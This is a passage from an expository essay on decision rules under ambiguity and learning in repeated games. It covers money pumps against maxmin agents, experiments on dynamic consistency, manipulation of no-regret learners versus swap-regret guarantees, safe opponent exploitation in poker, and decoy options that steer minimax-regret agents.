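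Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider restrict the set of priors instead. A set is rectangular, for a given kind of news, if it contains every combination of one prior's probabilities for the news with other priors' probabilities after the news. The agent's set for the coin and the port is not rectangular. Any prior in it that gives heads a probability of 0.2 after "match" gives heads 0.8 after "no match", which averages to 0.5. A rectangular set must also contain a distribution that gives heads 0.2 after either announcement, and therefore 0.2 overall. With such a set, the agent values the ticket at 20 dollars from the start, so it accepts 40 dollars for the ticket before the messenger arrives and has no preference to reverse later.

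Elga and Gustafsson's argument doesn't apply to this agent because it no longer trusts the coin more than the port. The agent avoids the money pump, but it sells a ticket worth 50 dollars on average for 40 dollars and would have accepted 21. The same effect occurs in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's urn example. If the agent expects to learn whether the ball is yellow, a rectangular set of priors lets the probability of black range from 1/9 to 1, even though the agent knows it is 1/3.

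A set that is rectangular for one kind of news may not be for another. In the urn example, the agent's original set is rectangular if the agent expects to learn whether the ball is black. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should also cover the other kinds of news. If the stranger chooses the news, it can take advantage of the agent whether or not the agent rebuilds its set. If the set stays fixed, the stranger can look for news that the set was not built for. If the agent rebuilds its set whenever it expects a new kind of news, the stranger can lower the agent's price for the coin ticket from 50 to 20 just by announcing that the messenger is coming.

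After the news, Bewley's agent finds the ticket better than 40 dollars under some priors and worse under others, so it cannot rank them and keeps what it has. It makes only trades that are better under every prior, so its trades cannot add up to a sure loss. Gustafsson has argued elsewhere that agents with incomplete preferences are also vulnerable to money pumps. For example, an agent that swaps freely between options it cannot rank could swap 41 dollars for the ticket and then the ticket for 40 dollars.

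Marciano Siniscalchi favours an agent that looks ahead and takes its future choices as given. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that this agent avoids the dominated choices in their own examples, but object that it will pay to avoid information. They think a statistician who chose not to look at the data should be embarrassed. They also think a smoker can sensibly throw away cigarettes to resist a craving, because the craving is physical, whereas the agent chose its way of representing uncertainty and could change it.

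The forward-looking agent can answer that it never had the option of keeping the ticket for free, since it would have sold the ticket after the news, so paying 5 dollars was its best choice. This is a fair defence, but the agent's owner is still 5 dollars worse off than with a Bayesian or a resolute agent.

### Two bookies

Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal by imagining that the agent plays against a bookie who chooses a distribution from the agent's set to make it lose. They show that if the bookie has to choose before the news arrives, the agent in equilibrium follows the rule that looks best before the news. If the bookie chooses after hearing the news, the agent follows the rule that looks best after it.

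In the coin example, a bookie who chooses early must set u before the messenger speaks. If the bookie sets u to 0.2, heads has a probability of 0.2 after "match" and 0.8 after "no match". The ticket is worth 50 on average whatever u is, so the agent should keep it. A bookie who chooses late can set u to 0.2 after "match" and 0.8 after "no match". The ticket is then worth 20 after either message, so the agent is right to sell it for 40.

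Grünwald and Halpern give a similar example with a prediction. An event has a probability of 2/3, and the agent will observe a signal that may be related to the event in any way. Before observing the signal, the agent's best rule is to ignore it and always predict the event, which is wrong a third of the time. After observing any signal, the agent does best to predict by tossing a fair coin, which is wrong half the time. They see no real inconsistency, as long as the agent knows which game it is playing and uses that game's rule throughout.

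If the set of priors is rectangular, any rule that is best after the news was also best before it, so the bookie gains nothing by waiting. If the agent has a single prior, the bookie has only one prior to choose, so the two games are the same.

An agent can use this distinction to decide when to stick to its plan. After hearing the messenger, the stranger cannot change the chance that a foreign port will close, so the agent should keep the coin ticket. But a shipper that can rewrite a hidden contract after hearing the agent's answer is like the bookie who chooses late. Avoiding information can make sense against such a shipper, because the news helps the shipper too. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept this reason for commitment in games against real opponents, but they object when the agent is only guarding against its own later judgment.

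In the games, the bookie chooses only the probabilities. If the stranger had seen the coin, an offer of 40 dollars would suggest that it landed heads, and the agent should keep the ticket for that reason alone.

### Do people reverse their choices?

In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020), Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues had 157 people in Rotterdam bet on a card from a bag of 200. The bag held 66 red cards, and the other 134 were blue or yellow in a proportion another participant had privately chosen. The mix was the same among odd-numbered and even-numbered cards. Each person named one colour to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even, and a winning bet paid 10 euros.

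Betting on blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones is a hedge that wins with 67 cards whatever the mix, while betting on red for both wins with only 66. The hedge is therefore worth 5 cents more, and it carries no ambiguity. The participants then learned whether the card was odd or even and could choose again. A bet on blue or yellow was now ambiguous, so someone who disliked ambiguity would be tempted to switch to red.

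A separate test classified 51 people as ambiguity-averse and 66 as ambiguity-neutral. Among the ambiguity-averse, 47 per cent chose differently after the news than they had planned, compared with 21 per cent of the neutral group. Of the 22 ambiguity-averse people who had picked the hedge, 17 switched to red when they heard the news and 4 kept to their plan. Bleichrodt and colleagues also tested consequentialism, which requires people to choose as if the possibilities ruled out by the news had never existed. The two groups violated it about equally often (26 and 21 per cent).

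This is good evidence that people make the reversal that a money pump relies on, but the stakes were tiny. Of the 157 participants, 43 bet on red for both kinds of card, giving up the extra winning card. They included 18 of the 19 ambiguity-averse people who seemed to satisfy both principles. Participants didn't know a second choice was coming, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have looked ahead or committed themselves. Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012), who had asked people only to imagine the news, found that the same share satisfied consequentialism, 73 per cent, and that people gave up their plans more readily than they gave up consequentialism.

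Caferra, Hey and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, tried to identify how each person plans. They asked 116 economics students in Bari to divide 40 units of money between two outcomes. Chance then picked one outcome, and the students divided the amount they had put on it between two further outcomes. The students could estimate the probabilities only by watching coloured squares change places on a screen. Half the students played for real money. Caferra and colleagues fitted four models to each student's choices and picked the one that fitted best.

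| Type | Paid students (58) | Unpaid students (58) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility maximiser | 33 | 39 |
| Resolute | 21 | 14 |
| Sophisticated (looks ahead) | 1 | 0 |
| Myopic (treats each stage as the last) | 3 | 5 |

By this count, very few students were dynamically inconsistent, but the method does not distinguish the other types well. When Caferra and colleagues applied it to simulated choices, it identified every myopic agent but only half of the expected-utility maximisers. It labelled 38 per cent of the maximisers as resolute, so the count of resolute students may be too high. In the fitted models, the students' ranges reached only about 5 per cent above and below the true probabilities, so most students may have faced too little ambiguity to change their plans. The card experiment, in which nobody could estimate the mix, is the better test of whether ambiguity aversion leads to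 reversals.

### When nobody offers the pump

Nobody tried to money-pump the participants in either experiment. Grünwald and Halpern note that in most practical situations the agent does not face a bookie who wants it to suffer.

The stranger's scheme works only if the stranger knows how the agent updates, can find news that links a clear event to a murky one, and can deliver or withhold that news. The agent must also have nobody else to trade with. If a rival buyer who knows that the coin is fair will pay 49 dollars for the ticket after the news, the agent will sell to the rival for almost the full value, and so would pay at most 1 dollar to avoid the news. Competition between counterparties can therefore remove most of the loss without changing the agent's decision rule.

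The reversal can cost the agent money even when nobody has planned it. If the messenger's announcement appears in a newspaper and an honest dealer happens to offer 40 dollars, the maxmin agent sells a ticket worth 50 dollars, for an average loss of 10 dollars. An agent that avoids news also loses whatever the news would have been worth in its other decisions.

At least the owner can easily spot sure losses. Anyone who sees that the agent sold two tickets for 72 dollars that together were sure to pay 100 can tell that something went wrong, without knowing any probabilities. An informed seller is much harder to spot, because any single loss could be bad luck.

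## Repeated play against an opponent who adapts

A software agent may deal with the same stranger hundreds of times, and each then has a record of what the other has done. The agent now has to predict the stranger's next move instead of a strike, and the stranger can work out what the agent expects before choosing that move.

### Losing every round of matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same time. The agent wins a dollar from the opponent if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. Either player can break even on average by tossing their coin, so the value of the game is zero.

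Suppose a Bayesian agent thinks the stranger shows heads with a fixed but unknown probability, and at first considers every value equally likely. After n rounds with h heads, it assigns heads in the next round a probability of (h + 1) / (n + 2). It shows the side it thinks more likely, or heads in a tie. A stranger who knows this rule can calculate the agent's choice and show the other side.

| Round | Agent's probability of heads | Agent shows | Stranger shows |
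|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Heads | Tails |
| 2 | 1/3 | Tails | Heads |
| 3 | 1/2 | Heads | Tails |
| 4 | 2/5 | Tails | Heads |

The pattern continues, and the agent loses a dollar in every round. If it had always shown heads against the same moves, it would have broken even. Its estimate settles at one half, the true share of heads, so the agent can't detect the problem from the estimate.

A more sophisticated model doesn't solve this. If the agent learned to expect alternation, the stranger would calculate the agent's new choice and show the other side again. Hartline gives the general proof for payoffs between 0 and 1. An adversary facing a deterministic learning rule can give a payoff of 0 to the action the rule is about to choose and 1 to all the others. The rule then earns nothing, but at least one action was chosen in no more than half the rounds and would have earned at least 1/2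 a round on average. Every deterministic rule therefore has a worst-case regret of at least 1/2 a round. In matching pennies, a win and a loss are two dollars apart, so the regret is a dollar a round. This also applies to a maxmin agent that picks a side without randomising.

### Calibrated forecasts

Statisticians found the same problem in forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability it announces. Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that a Bayesian forecaster is certain, under its own prior, that it will be calibrated in the long run. David Oakes proved in 1985 that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated on every possible sequence of events.

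In an example from Dawid's comment on Oakes's paper, an adversary sees each forecast and makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below one half. The event then happens every day the forecast is 0.45 and never when it is 0.55, and every forecast is wrong by at least one half. A stranger can't control strikes this way, but can easily control their own next move.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can make its long-run calibration error as small as it likes on any sequence, even if the adversary knows its method and all its past forecasts. The adversary must, however, choose each outcome before learning the forecast drawn for that day. If the forecaster chooses at random between, say, 0.49 and 0.51, the adversary doesn't know which side of one half the forecast will be on.

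### A Bayesian agent that expects to be predicted

A Bayesian can reply that the losing agent had a bad prior, because it gave no weight to an opponent who could predict its choices. If the agent thinks the stranger is equally likely to show heads or tails, both choices have an expected payoff of zero, so it is free to toss the coin. But expected-utility theory doesn't require it to toss, and an indifferent agent that always shows heads loses every round to a stranger who knows this.

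The agent has a reason to toss if its prior covers how the stranger chooses. Suppose it gives probability r to a predictor, who always works out the agent's deliberate choices but can't see a hidden coin toss. Otherwise, it thinks, the stranger shows heads 60 per cent of the time whatever the agent does. Then

value of showing heads = −r + 0.2 · (1 − r)

value of tossing = 0

and the agent tosses if r is above 1/6. If r starts at 1 per cent, the agent begins by showing heads. A predictor is 2.5 times as likely as the other kind of stranger to beat it in any round, so four straight losses raise r to about 28 per cent and the agent starts tossing. It loses four dollars instead of a dollar every round.

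The agent's prior must treat a hidden toss as a separate option with its own consequences. If the agent thought the stranger's move was independent of how it chose, a toss would be worth the average of heads and tails and could never be strictly better than both. The prior must also describe the right kind of predictor. Under this prior, a predictor never loses to a deliberate choice, so a stranger who knows the prior can lose the first round on purpose, which sends r to zero, and then win every round after that. To prevent this, the agent would have needed to give some weight to predictors who sometimes lose on purpose, but the stranger could then look for a trick that the revised prior leaves out.

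Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if each player gives some weight to what the other will actually do, their play comes close to an equilibrium. John Nachbar argued in 1997 that this condition is hard to meet in games like matching pennies, because a player's best response to a natural set of possible opponents is often a strategy the other player hasn't considered.

### Multiplicative weights

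A no-regret algorithm avoids the problem of choosing a prior over opponents. The best-known one is multiplicative weights, which Hartline calls exponential weights. It works as follows:

1. Give each of the k actions a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the round, work out what each action would have earned, on a scale from 0 to h. Multiply its weight by (1 + ε) raised to the power of its payoff divided by h.

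The number ε is the learning rate. In matching pennies we can add a dollar to every payoff, so a win pays $2 and a loss pays nothing. If ε is 1, the weight of the side that would have won doubles after each round. After the stranger shows tails, heads and heads, the weight on heads is 4 and the weight on tails is 2, so the agent shows heads with probability 2/3.

A smaller learning rate makes the agent react less to each round. If it plays n rounds and sets ε to √(ln k / n), then

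expected regret per round ≤ 2h · √(ln k / n)

The stranger may know the algorithm and the current weights, but not the random draw. In matching pennies, either always playing heads or always playing tails at least breaks even over the whole record, so the regret bound also limits the agent's expected loss. That limit is an average of 33 cents a round over 100 rounds, 11 cents over 1,000 and 3 cents over 10,000.

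In many deals, the agent sees only the payoff of the action it took. It can estimate the payoffs of the other actions by occasionally trying actions at random and dividing each payoff it observes by the probability of having chosen that action. Hartline cites an upper bound on this method's loss of about 20 cents a round over 1,000 rounds of matching pennies.

An opponent who knows the algorithm can win part of what these limits allow. Suppose the stranger alternates heads and tails against an agent with a learning rate suited to 1,000 rounds, about 0.026. After each heads, the agent is slightly more likely to play heads, so the stranger wins 1.3 cents on average by playing tails. Over 1,000 rounds, the stranger wins about 6.50 dollars, compared with 1,000 dollars against the deterministic agent.

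*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that this kind of loss is common to a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. In zero-sum games, an opponent can play a fixed strategy and profit while the learner is still trying out bad actions, which earns more when the learning rate is low, or it can alternate, which earns more when the rate is high. Over n rounds, the learner does best with a rate proportional to 1/√n, and its total loss then grows in proportion to √n. Its loss per round shrinks towards zero, but an agent that meets each stranger only a few dozen times gets little protection.

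### How an opponent manipulates a no-regret learner

In zero-sum games, a no-regret learner gets at least the value of the game in the long run, but most trade isn't zero-sum. Deng and colleagues give a game in which an opponent earns far more than the Stackelberg value from a no-regret learner. In this version, each cell gives the stranger's payoff in dollars first and the agent's second.

| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Middle | Agent plays Right |
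|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger plays Top | 0, 0.10 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Stranger plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The stranger wants to play Bottom while the agent plays Right. But if the agent expects the stranger to play Bottom more than half the time, its best response is Middle, and the stranger loses 2 dollars. If it expects Bottom between one time in eleven and half the time, it plays Right, and the stranger earns at most 0. If it expects Bottom less often than that, it plays Left, and the stranger earns 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

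Now suppose the agent and the stranger play 1,000 rounds, and the agent always chooses the action that would have earned the most so far. The stranger plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the rest.

| Rounds | Stranger plays | Agent plays | Stranger earns | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

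Middle would have been the best choice in the last 450 rounds, but it would have lost 500 dollars in the first half, so its total doesn't catch up with Right's until the final round. The agent earns 0 overall. Always playing Middle or Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have lost 450 dollars, so the agent has no external regret. The stranger has earned 90 cents a round, and would earn closer to a dollar if the 10-cent payoff for Left were smaller.

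The attack works on any mean-based learner, which is one that rarely chooses an action whose total payoff so far is clearly behind the best. Multiplicative weights is mean-based, and so is a Bayesian agent that assumes the stranger plays a fixed mix of Top and Bottom, since it best-responds to the frequencies it has seen. By round 551, the Bayesian agent's probability for Bottom has reached about one in eleven and it switches to Right. The probability doesn't reach one half until the end. The stranger only needs to know the payoffs and that the agent learns in this way.

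### Learning without swap regret

The agent in this game does have swap regret. In the 450 rounds when it played Right, the stranger always played Bottom, so replacing Right with Middle would have earned 450 dollars. An agent without swap regret would notice this quickly because, as Hartline explains, it keeps a separate record of what happens while it plays each action. Its record for Right starts when it first switches to Right, and after a few rounds of Bottom that record favours Middle.

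Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a general way to build an agent with low swap regret. The agent runs one no-regret algorithm for each action and, in every round, picks one of these algorithms at random to choose the action. It sets the probabilities so that each action's algorithm is picked with the same probability as the action is played. Each algorithm weights what it learns from a round by its probability of being picked in that round. With three actions and payoffs that differ by at most $2, a version of this method limits swap regret to 23 cents a round over 1,000 rounds and 7 cents a round over 10,000.

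Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can earn more than the Stackelberg value per round from such an agent in the long run. The argument groups the rounds by the agent's action. In the rounds where the agent played Right, the stranger's moves averaged out to some mix. Because the agent has no swap regret, Right was a best response to that mix, up to a vanishing error. The stranger could have gotten the same response by openly committing to the mix, so on average the stranger earned no more than the Stackelberg value in these rounds. The same is true of every other action.

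An agent that best-responds to calibrated forecasts of its opponent's moves has no swap regret, because each action it plays is a best response to the distribution of the opponent's moves in the rounds where it plays that action. A Bayesian agent that best-responds to its beliefs lacks this guarantee when the opponent can make those beliefs miscalibrated.

An agent with only two actions doesn't need a special algorithm. It can change its choices in three ways, by always using the first action, always using the second, or swapping the two. The gain from swapping is the sum of the gains from the other two changes, so if neither of those helps, swapping doesn't either. This applies to an agent that only accepts or refuses a standard offer, but not to the buyer in the daily sale, who needs one plan for 60-dollar days and another for 100-dollar days.

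*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows how much an opponent can gain from an agent that does have swap regret. If an algorithm has total swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an opponent earns R/2 more than the Stackelberg value over the same number of rounds. But the paper designs this game to fit the algorithm's weakness, and gives the opponent eight actions if the agent has three. An agent may therefore have swap regret in a particular game without being manipulable in that game.

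An opponent can still earn the Stackelberg value from an agent with no swap regret, but it must first find the strategy that earns that value, as Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) point out in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* If the opponent doesn't know the agent's payoffs, finding that strategy can take exponentially many rounds against a mean-based learner in games where it takes far fewer against an agent with no swap regret. Brown and colleagues also show that a stronger regret guarantee can lower the agent's own earnings. When both players use algorithms with no swap regret, in almost any game where every equilibrium requires randomising, at least one of them would do better by switching to its Stackelberg strategy.

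Convergence can be slow when mistakes cost the agent little. In one of Hartline's examples, a mistake might cost the agent a cent and earn the opponent a dollar. If the agent's regret is still half a cent a round, the opponent can earn 50 cents a round above the Stackelberg value.

### Private information and several learners

Games in which a player has private information are called Bayesian games, whether or not the players are Bayesian agents. In the daily sale, the buyer might run a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each kind of day. Mansour and colleagues show that in some games an opponent can still manipulate a player who does this.

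The agent has to compare whole plans, such as "buy only on 100-dollar days", but its behaviour may fit several mixtures of plans. If it buys half the time on each kind of day, it might be mixing "always buy" with "never buy", or "buy only on 60-dollar days" with "buy only on 100-dollar days". The effect of swapping one plan for another depends on which mixture is assumed. Mansour and colleagues define a measure, polytope swap regret, that counts regret only if it remains under every mixture that fits the behaviour. An agent with no polytope swap regret can't be manipulated. Aviad Rubinstein and Junyao Zhao later showed that this condition is also necessary in Bayesian games, if the opponent may have more actions than in the game where the regret arose.

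*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* describes the record of play as a whole instead of round by round. It uses this description to define a measure called profile swap regret. Keeping this regret low is both necessary and sufficient for an algorithm to resist manipulation, including in games with several moves in sequence, such as bargaining. The paper gives an efficient algorithm whose total profile swap regret grows no faster than √n. But measuring the profile swap regret in a given record is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. An owner can install an algorithm with this guarantee, but may be unable to tell from another agent's record whether that agent was open to manipulation.

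The guarantee for one agent also doesn't extend to a group. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, consider sellers who use pricing algorithms on a marketplace. Even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the marketplace's owner may earn more by varying its strategy over time than by committing to one. The sellers could prevent this by sharing secret random numbers and acting as one player, but competitors may not trust each other, and regulators often restrict what they can share.

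Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the sellers without shared random numbers, as long as every seller takes part and knows the others' payoffs. The algorithms compute a Nash equilibrium among the sellers in every round, which no known method does quickly in large games. Collina and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can give the same protection in every game.

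### The maxmin agent's security strategy

A maxmin agent can prepare for an adaptive opponent by putting every possible strategy in its set of priors, including strategies that respond to its own past moves. It then chooses the mixture x of its actions that solves

max over x of min over y of U(x, y)

where y is the opponent's mixture and U the agent's expected payoff. This is its security strategy. The agent must count its own randomisation as a hedge against the opponent's choice, which the envelope example showed it may not do.

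In matching pennies, the security strategy is to choose heads or tails by a fair coin toss. The agent then breaks even on average against any opponent, including one who knows its method and one who has shown heads a thousand times in a row. The set of opponent strategies it considers possible still includes some that show heads a thousand times and then tails, so the record doesn't change the worst case it guards against. In other zero-sum games, the security strategy can profit when an opponent makes a plain mistake, but the agent doesn't adjust its play to profit more.

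When the game isn't zero-sum, this protection can greatly benefit the other side. In the Top and Bottom game, Right is the agent's security strategy because it always pays 0, while any mixture that includes Left or Middle could lose money. If the agent plays Right, the stranger can play Bottom every time.

| Agent | What the stranger does | Stranger earns per round | Agent earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|
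| Bayesian that assumes a fixed mix | Top in the first half, Bottom in the second | 0.90 | 0 |
| Learner with no swap regret, in the long run | Top throughout | 0 | 0.10 |
| Maxmin with every strategy in its set | Bottom throughout | 2 | 0 |

The maxmin agent never loses money, as guaranteed. It earns only 10 cents a round less than the learner with no swap regret, but the stranger earns 2 dollars a round more against the maxmin agent than against the learner. The stranger gains the most against the most cautious agent.

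A maxmin agent could also learn from past rounds while remaining cautious, for example by believing that the probability of Bottom is within 0.1 of the frequency it has seen. The stranger's attack in two halves now earns nothing, because the agent plays Right from the start and the stranger loses 2 dollars a round in the first half. But if the stranger plays Bottom 59 per cent of the time throughout, the agent allows for a probability as low as 0.49, at which Middle would lose money. It therefore keeps playing Right, and the stranger earns 36 cents a round, whereas Middle would have earned the agent 18 cents a round.

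### Exploiting weak opponents on a budget

An agent with a security strategy can depart from it when the opponent looks weak, while limiting its losses if it is wrong. Game theorists call this safe opponent exploitation. In matching pennies, an agent that thinks its opponent favours heads could show heads 55 per cent of the time. On average, it wins 10 cents a round if the opponent always shows heads, and loses at most 10 cents a round if the opponent was only pretending to favour heads.

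Poker offers better terms. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, work mainly with Leduc poker. Against one weak opponent whose strategy they knew, a mild departure from equilibrium captured 46 per cent of the best response's gain, with only 6 per cent of its exploitability. Their agent doesn't know its opponent's strategy, so it proceeds in steps:

1. It starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts how often the opponent takes each action in each kind of situation.
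2. It treats a frequency as a weakness only when the data place it clearly outside the equilibrium range, and then assumes the smallest deviation that fits the data.
3. It solves a version of the game in which the opponent follows this model with weight p and plays freely otherwise.
4. It calculates the most that any opponent could win from the resulting strategy, and plays it only if this is within a budget, set at 0.15 chips a hand. Otherwise it tries a smaller p.

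At p = 1, the agent best-responds to a single model, as a Bayesian agent would. At p = 0, it plays its security strategy. For values in between, it behaves like a maxmin agent whose set contains every opponent strategy that follows the model with probability p and is unrestricted otherwise.

Li and Huang tested the method on 24 scripted opponents over 800 hands each. By the end, it earned an average of 0.209 chips a hand more than equilibrium play, about 18 per cent of what a player who knew each opponent's strategy would have earned. A more cautious method, which waits for proof of profit before switching to a full best response, earned 0.034. A method that played a best response to the model half the time earned slightly more, 0.227, but the worst strategy it used could have lost 2.04 chips a hand.

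The budget was most useful against an opponent who played badly at first as a trap, then switched to the best response. Li and Huang's agent lost 0.009 chips a hand to this opponent, while the same agent without a budget lost 1.25. In three games, Li and Huang checked 36,000 hands against adaptive opponents and found no loss beyond the calculated limit. The limit holds even if the model of the opponent is wrong, because the agent checks the strategy it will actually play. A wrong model can only reduce the agent's gains or make it lose up to the budget.

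The agent gains little in short matches. When opponents deviated slightly in many situations, it found something to exploit in only 1 of 12 opponents over 800 hands, and in 7 of 12 over 5,000. In a larger version of the game, Li and Huang gave each of three opponents one bad mistake, which a best response could have exploited for at least 1.30 chips a hand. The agent won nothing extra from them in 800 hands, because the situation that exposed the mistake seldom came up.

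Li and Huang could calculate the maximum loss exactly because their games are small and zero-sum. In a large game, the agent could only estimate its maximum loss, so the budget would not be a guarantee. In a negotiation, the method would need a different measure of loss.

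## Decoy options and minimax-regret agents

The Bayesian and maxmin agents score each option on its own, so a counterparty cannot change which of two options they prefer by listing a third. It can do this to a minimax-regret agent, which scores an option by how far it might fall short of the best one on offer. Leonard Savage proposed this rule in 1951. If M is the menu of available options, the regret of option f in state s is

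R(f, s) = [max over g in M of u(g(s))] − u(f(s))

and the agent picks the option whose largest regret over all states is smallest:

min over f in M of [max over s of R(f, s)]

A maxmin agent compares its options' worst payoffs without first subtracting the best available payoff in each state. Like the minimax-regret agent, the no-regret algorithms of the previous section measure shortfalls, but they do so over many past rounds, whereas the agent considers possible shortfalls before making a single choice.

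### A less pessimistic rule

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners of power stations and other infrastructure often prefer minimax regret to a worst-case rule. If every plan does badly in one disaster scenario, a worst-case planner picks the plan that is least bad in that scenario, even if its advantage there is tiny and it does much worse everywhere else. Minimax regret gives weight to the scenarios in which the choice makes a difference. Anderson and Zachary also simulated choices among three plans in two equally likely scenarios, with every cost drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret.

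The rule is still ambiguity-averse in the sense that it satisfies the same uncertainty-aversion axiom as the maxmin rule, according to *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013). But it trades very differently. In Hayashi's *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (2008), the agent judges each option by its highest expected regret over a set of priors. Suppose such an agent has our usual range of 0.3 to 0.6 for the strike and can buy the 100-dollar ticket at price b or do nothing. Doing nothing has an expected regret of at most 0.6 × (100 − b), and buying has one of at most 0.7 × b. The agent therefore buys below about 46 dollars. By the same calculation, it issues a ticket above that price, so it doesn't have the maxmin agent's gap from 30 to 60 dollars.

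The minimax-regret agent buys the shipping firm's ticket at 35 dollars, but it also buys the stranger's ticket at 44 dollars when the true probability is 0.35. It therefore lacks the maxmin agent's guarantee against better-informed traders, even when the true probability is inside its range.

### How a third option changes the choice

Suppose the agent must book a route for its owner's cargo before it knows whether the port will close. A freight broker offers route A, through the port, and route B, by rail. The broker can also list route C, through a rival port, which is profitable only if the first port closes. The table gives the owner's profit in hundreds of dollars.

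| Route | Port stays open | Port closes | Largest regret, A and B listed | Largest regret, all three listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 9 | – | 8 |

When only routes A and B are listed, A's largest regret is 3, because B would earn 3 more if the port closes. B's largest regret is 4, so the agent books A. Listing C raises the best possible profit after a closure from 5 to 9. A's regret in that state rises to 7 and B's to 4, so the agent switches to B, even though it never books C.

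A maxmin agent that allows any probability of closure books B from either menu, because the worst payoffs are 2 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C. A Bayesian agent with even odds books A from either menu, since A is worth 5 on average and the others 4.5 each. No Bayesian agent would book B from the longer menu, because A is the best route if the probability of a closure is below 8/15, and C is the best if it is above.

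The decoy, route C, also changes the choice of an agent that minimizes its highest expected regret over the probability range 0.3 to 0.6. With only A and B available, A's highest expected regret is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and B's is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, so the agent books A. When C is added, the highest expected regrets are 4.2 for A, 4 for B and 5.6 for C, so the agent books B. A maxmin agent with the same range values A at 4.4, B at 4.3 and C at 2.7, so it books A with or without C.

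A decoy cannot make a minimax-regret agent prefer B to A if A is better under every prior in the set. In a given state, regret compares every option with the same best payoff, so A's highest expected regret is lower than B's whatever else is on the menu. The decoy works here only because the range includes probabilities above 4/7, at which B is better than A. The switch costs the owner an average of 85 dollars if the true probability is 0.45 and 190 dollars if it is 0.3.

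### A broker who lists what nobody will buy

If the broker earns a larger commission on rail, it can list C to sell more of B. Bidders can use the same trick in public tenders. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms can game a planner who uses minimax regret to choose among their projects, because a project can affect the result without winning.

This works only if the agent believes that C is available, so an agent that asks for a firm quote, or checks whether the rival port has a berth, may defeat a fake listing. The broker must also be able to avoid delivering C at a loss, which could happen if another customer books it, and must know roughly how the agent scores the routes. If C pays nothing when the port stays open, it works on the agent that uses no probabilities if it pays between 600 and 1,300 dollars after a closure. Below that range the agent stays with A, and above it the agent books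 C. For the agent with a range of 0.3 to 0.6, C has to pay between about 840 and 1,160 dollars.

An agent that can randomize, and treats randomizing as a hedge, is harder to steer. From the first menu, it books A with probability 4/7 and B with probability 3/7. Once the broker lists C, the agent's best mixture is A with probability 8/15 and C with probability 7/15, so the broker sells no rail and has to deliver C nearly half the time. But the broker can use a weaker decoy. If C pays 700 dollars after a closure instead of 900, the agent never books C and books B with probability 5/7, up from 3/7.

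### Paying more than once

If bookings can be changed for a fee, the broker can charge the agent for switching. Suppose the agent has booked A. When the broker lists C, the agent will pay up to 300 dollars to change to B, because at any lower fee B's largest regret is still below A's. The broker then withdraws C. With only A and B to compare, the agent will pay up to 50 dollars to change back. The agent is back with A and up to 350 dollars poorer, and the broker can repeat the process by listing C again.

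The broker may not even need a decoy. As Anderson and Zachary note, comparing options two at a time by regret can lead to a cycle. For example:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When the agent chooses between X and Y, its maximum regret is 1 for X and 2 for Y, so it prefers X. It also prefers Y to Z and Z to X by the same margin. A broker who offers one swap at a time can charge up to half a unit for each and return the agent to its original option.

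Both schemes work only on an agent that treats each menu as if it were the last. An agent that foresaw C's withdrawal would know it would end up with A and less money, and would not pay. Hayashi's *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (2008) distinguishes two reasons why an agent that anticipates regret may abandon a plan: new information and a change in its opportunities. The broker uses the second and, unlike the stranger with the coin ticket, needs no new information. A record of past bookings would also help, because the agent could notice that it was about to pay for something it had recently paid to give up, and stop.

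### Is it a mistake to care about the menu?

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 because it violates a condition now often called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If an agent chooses B from a menu of A, B and C, it should also choose B when C is unavailable, but our agent then chooses A. Bayesian agents satisfy the condition, and so do maxmin agents, because adding or removing options never changes how they rank the others, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out.

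Defenders of minimax regret reply that the condition is too strong for someone who does not know the probabilities. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of it as the behavioural sign that an agent perceives ambiguity. This fits the Bayesian case, where an agent has one prior. Minimising expected regret then leads to the same choices as maximising expected utility, because the best available payoff in each state adds the same amount to every option's expected regret. With several priors, that amount depends on the prior, so it can alter the ranking.

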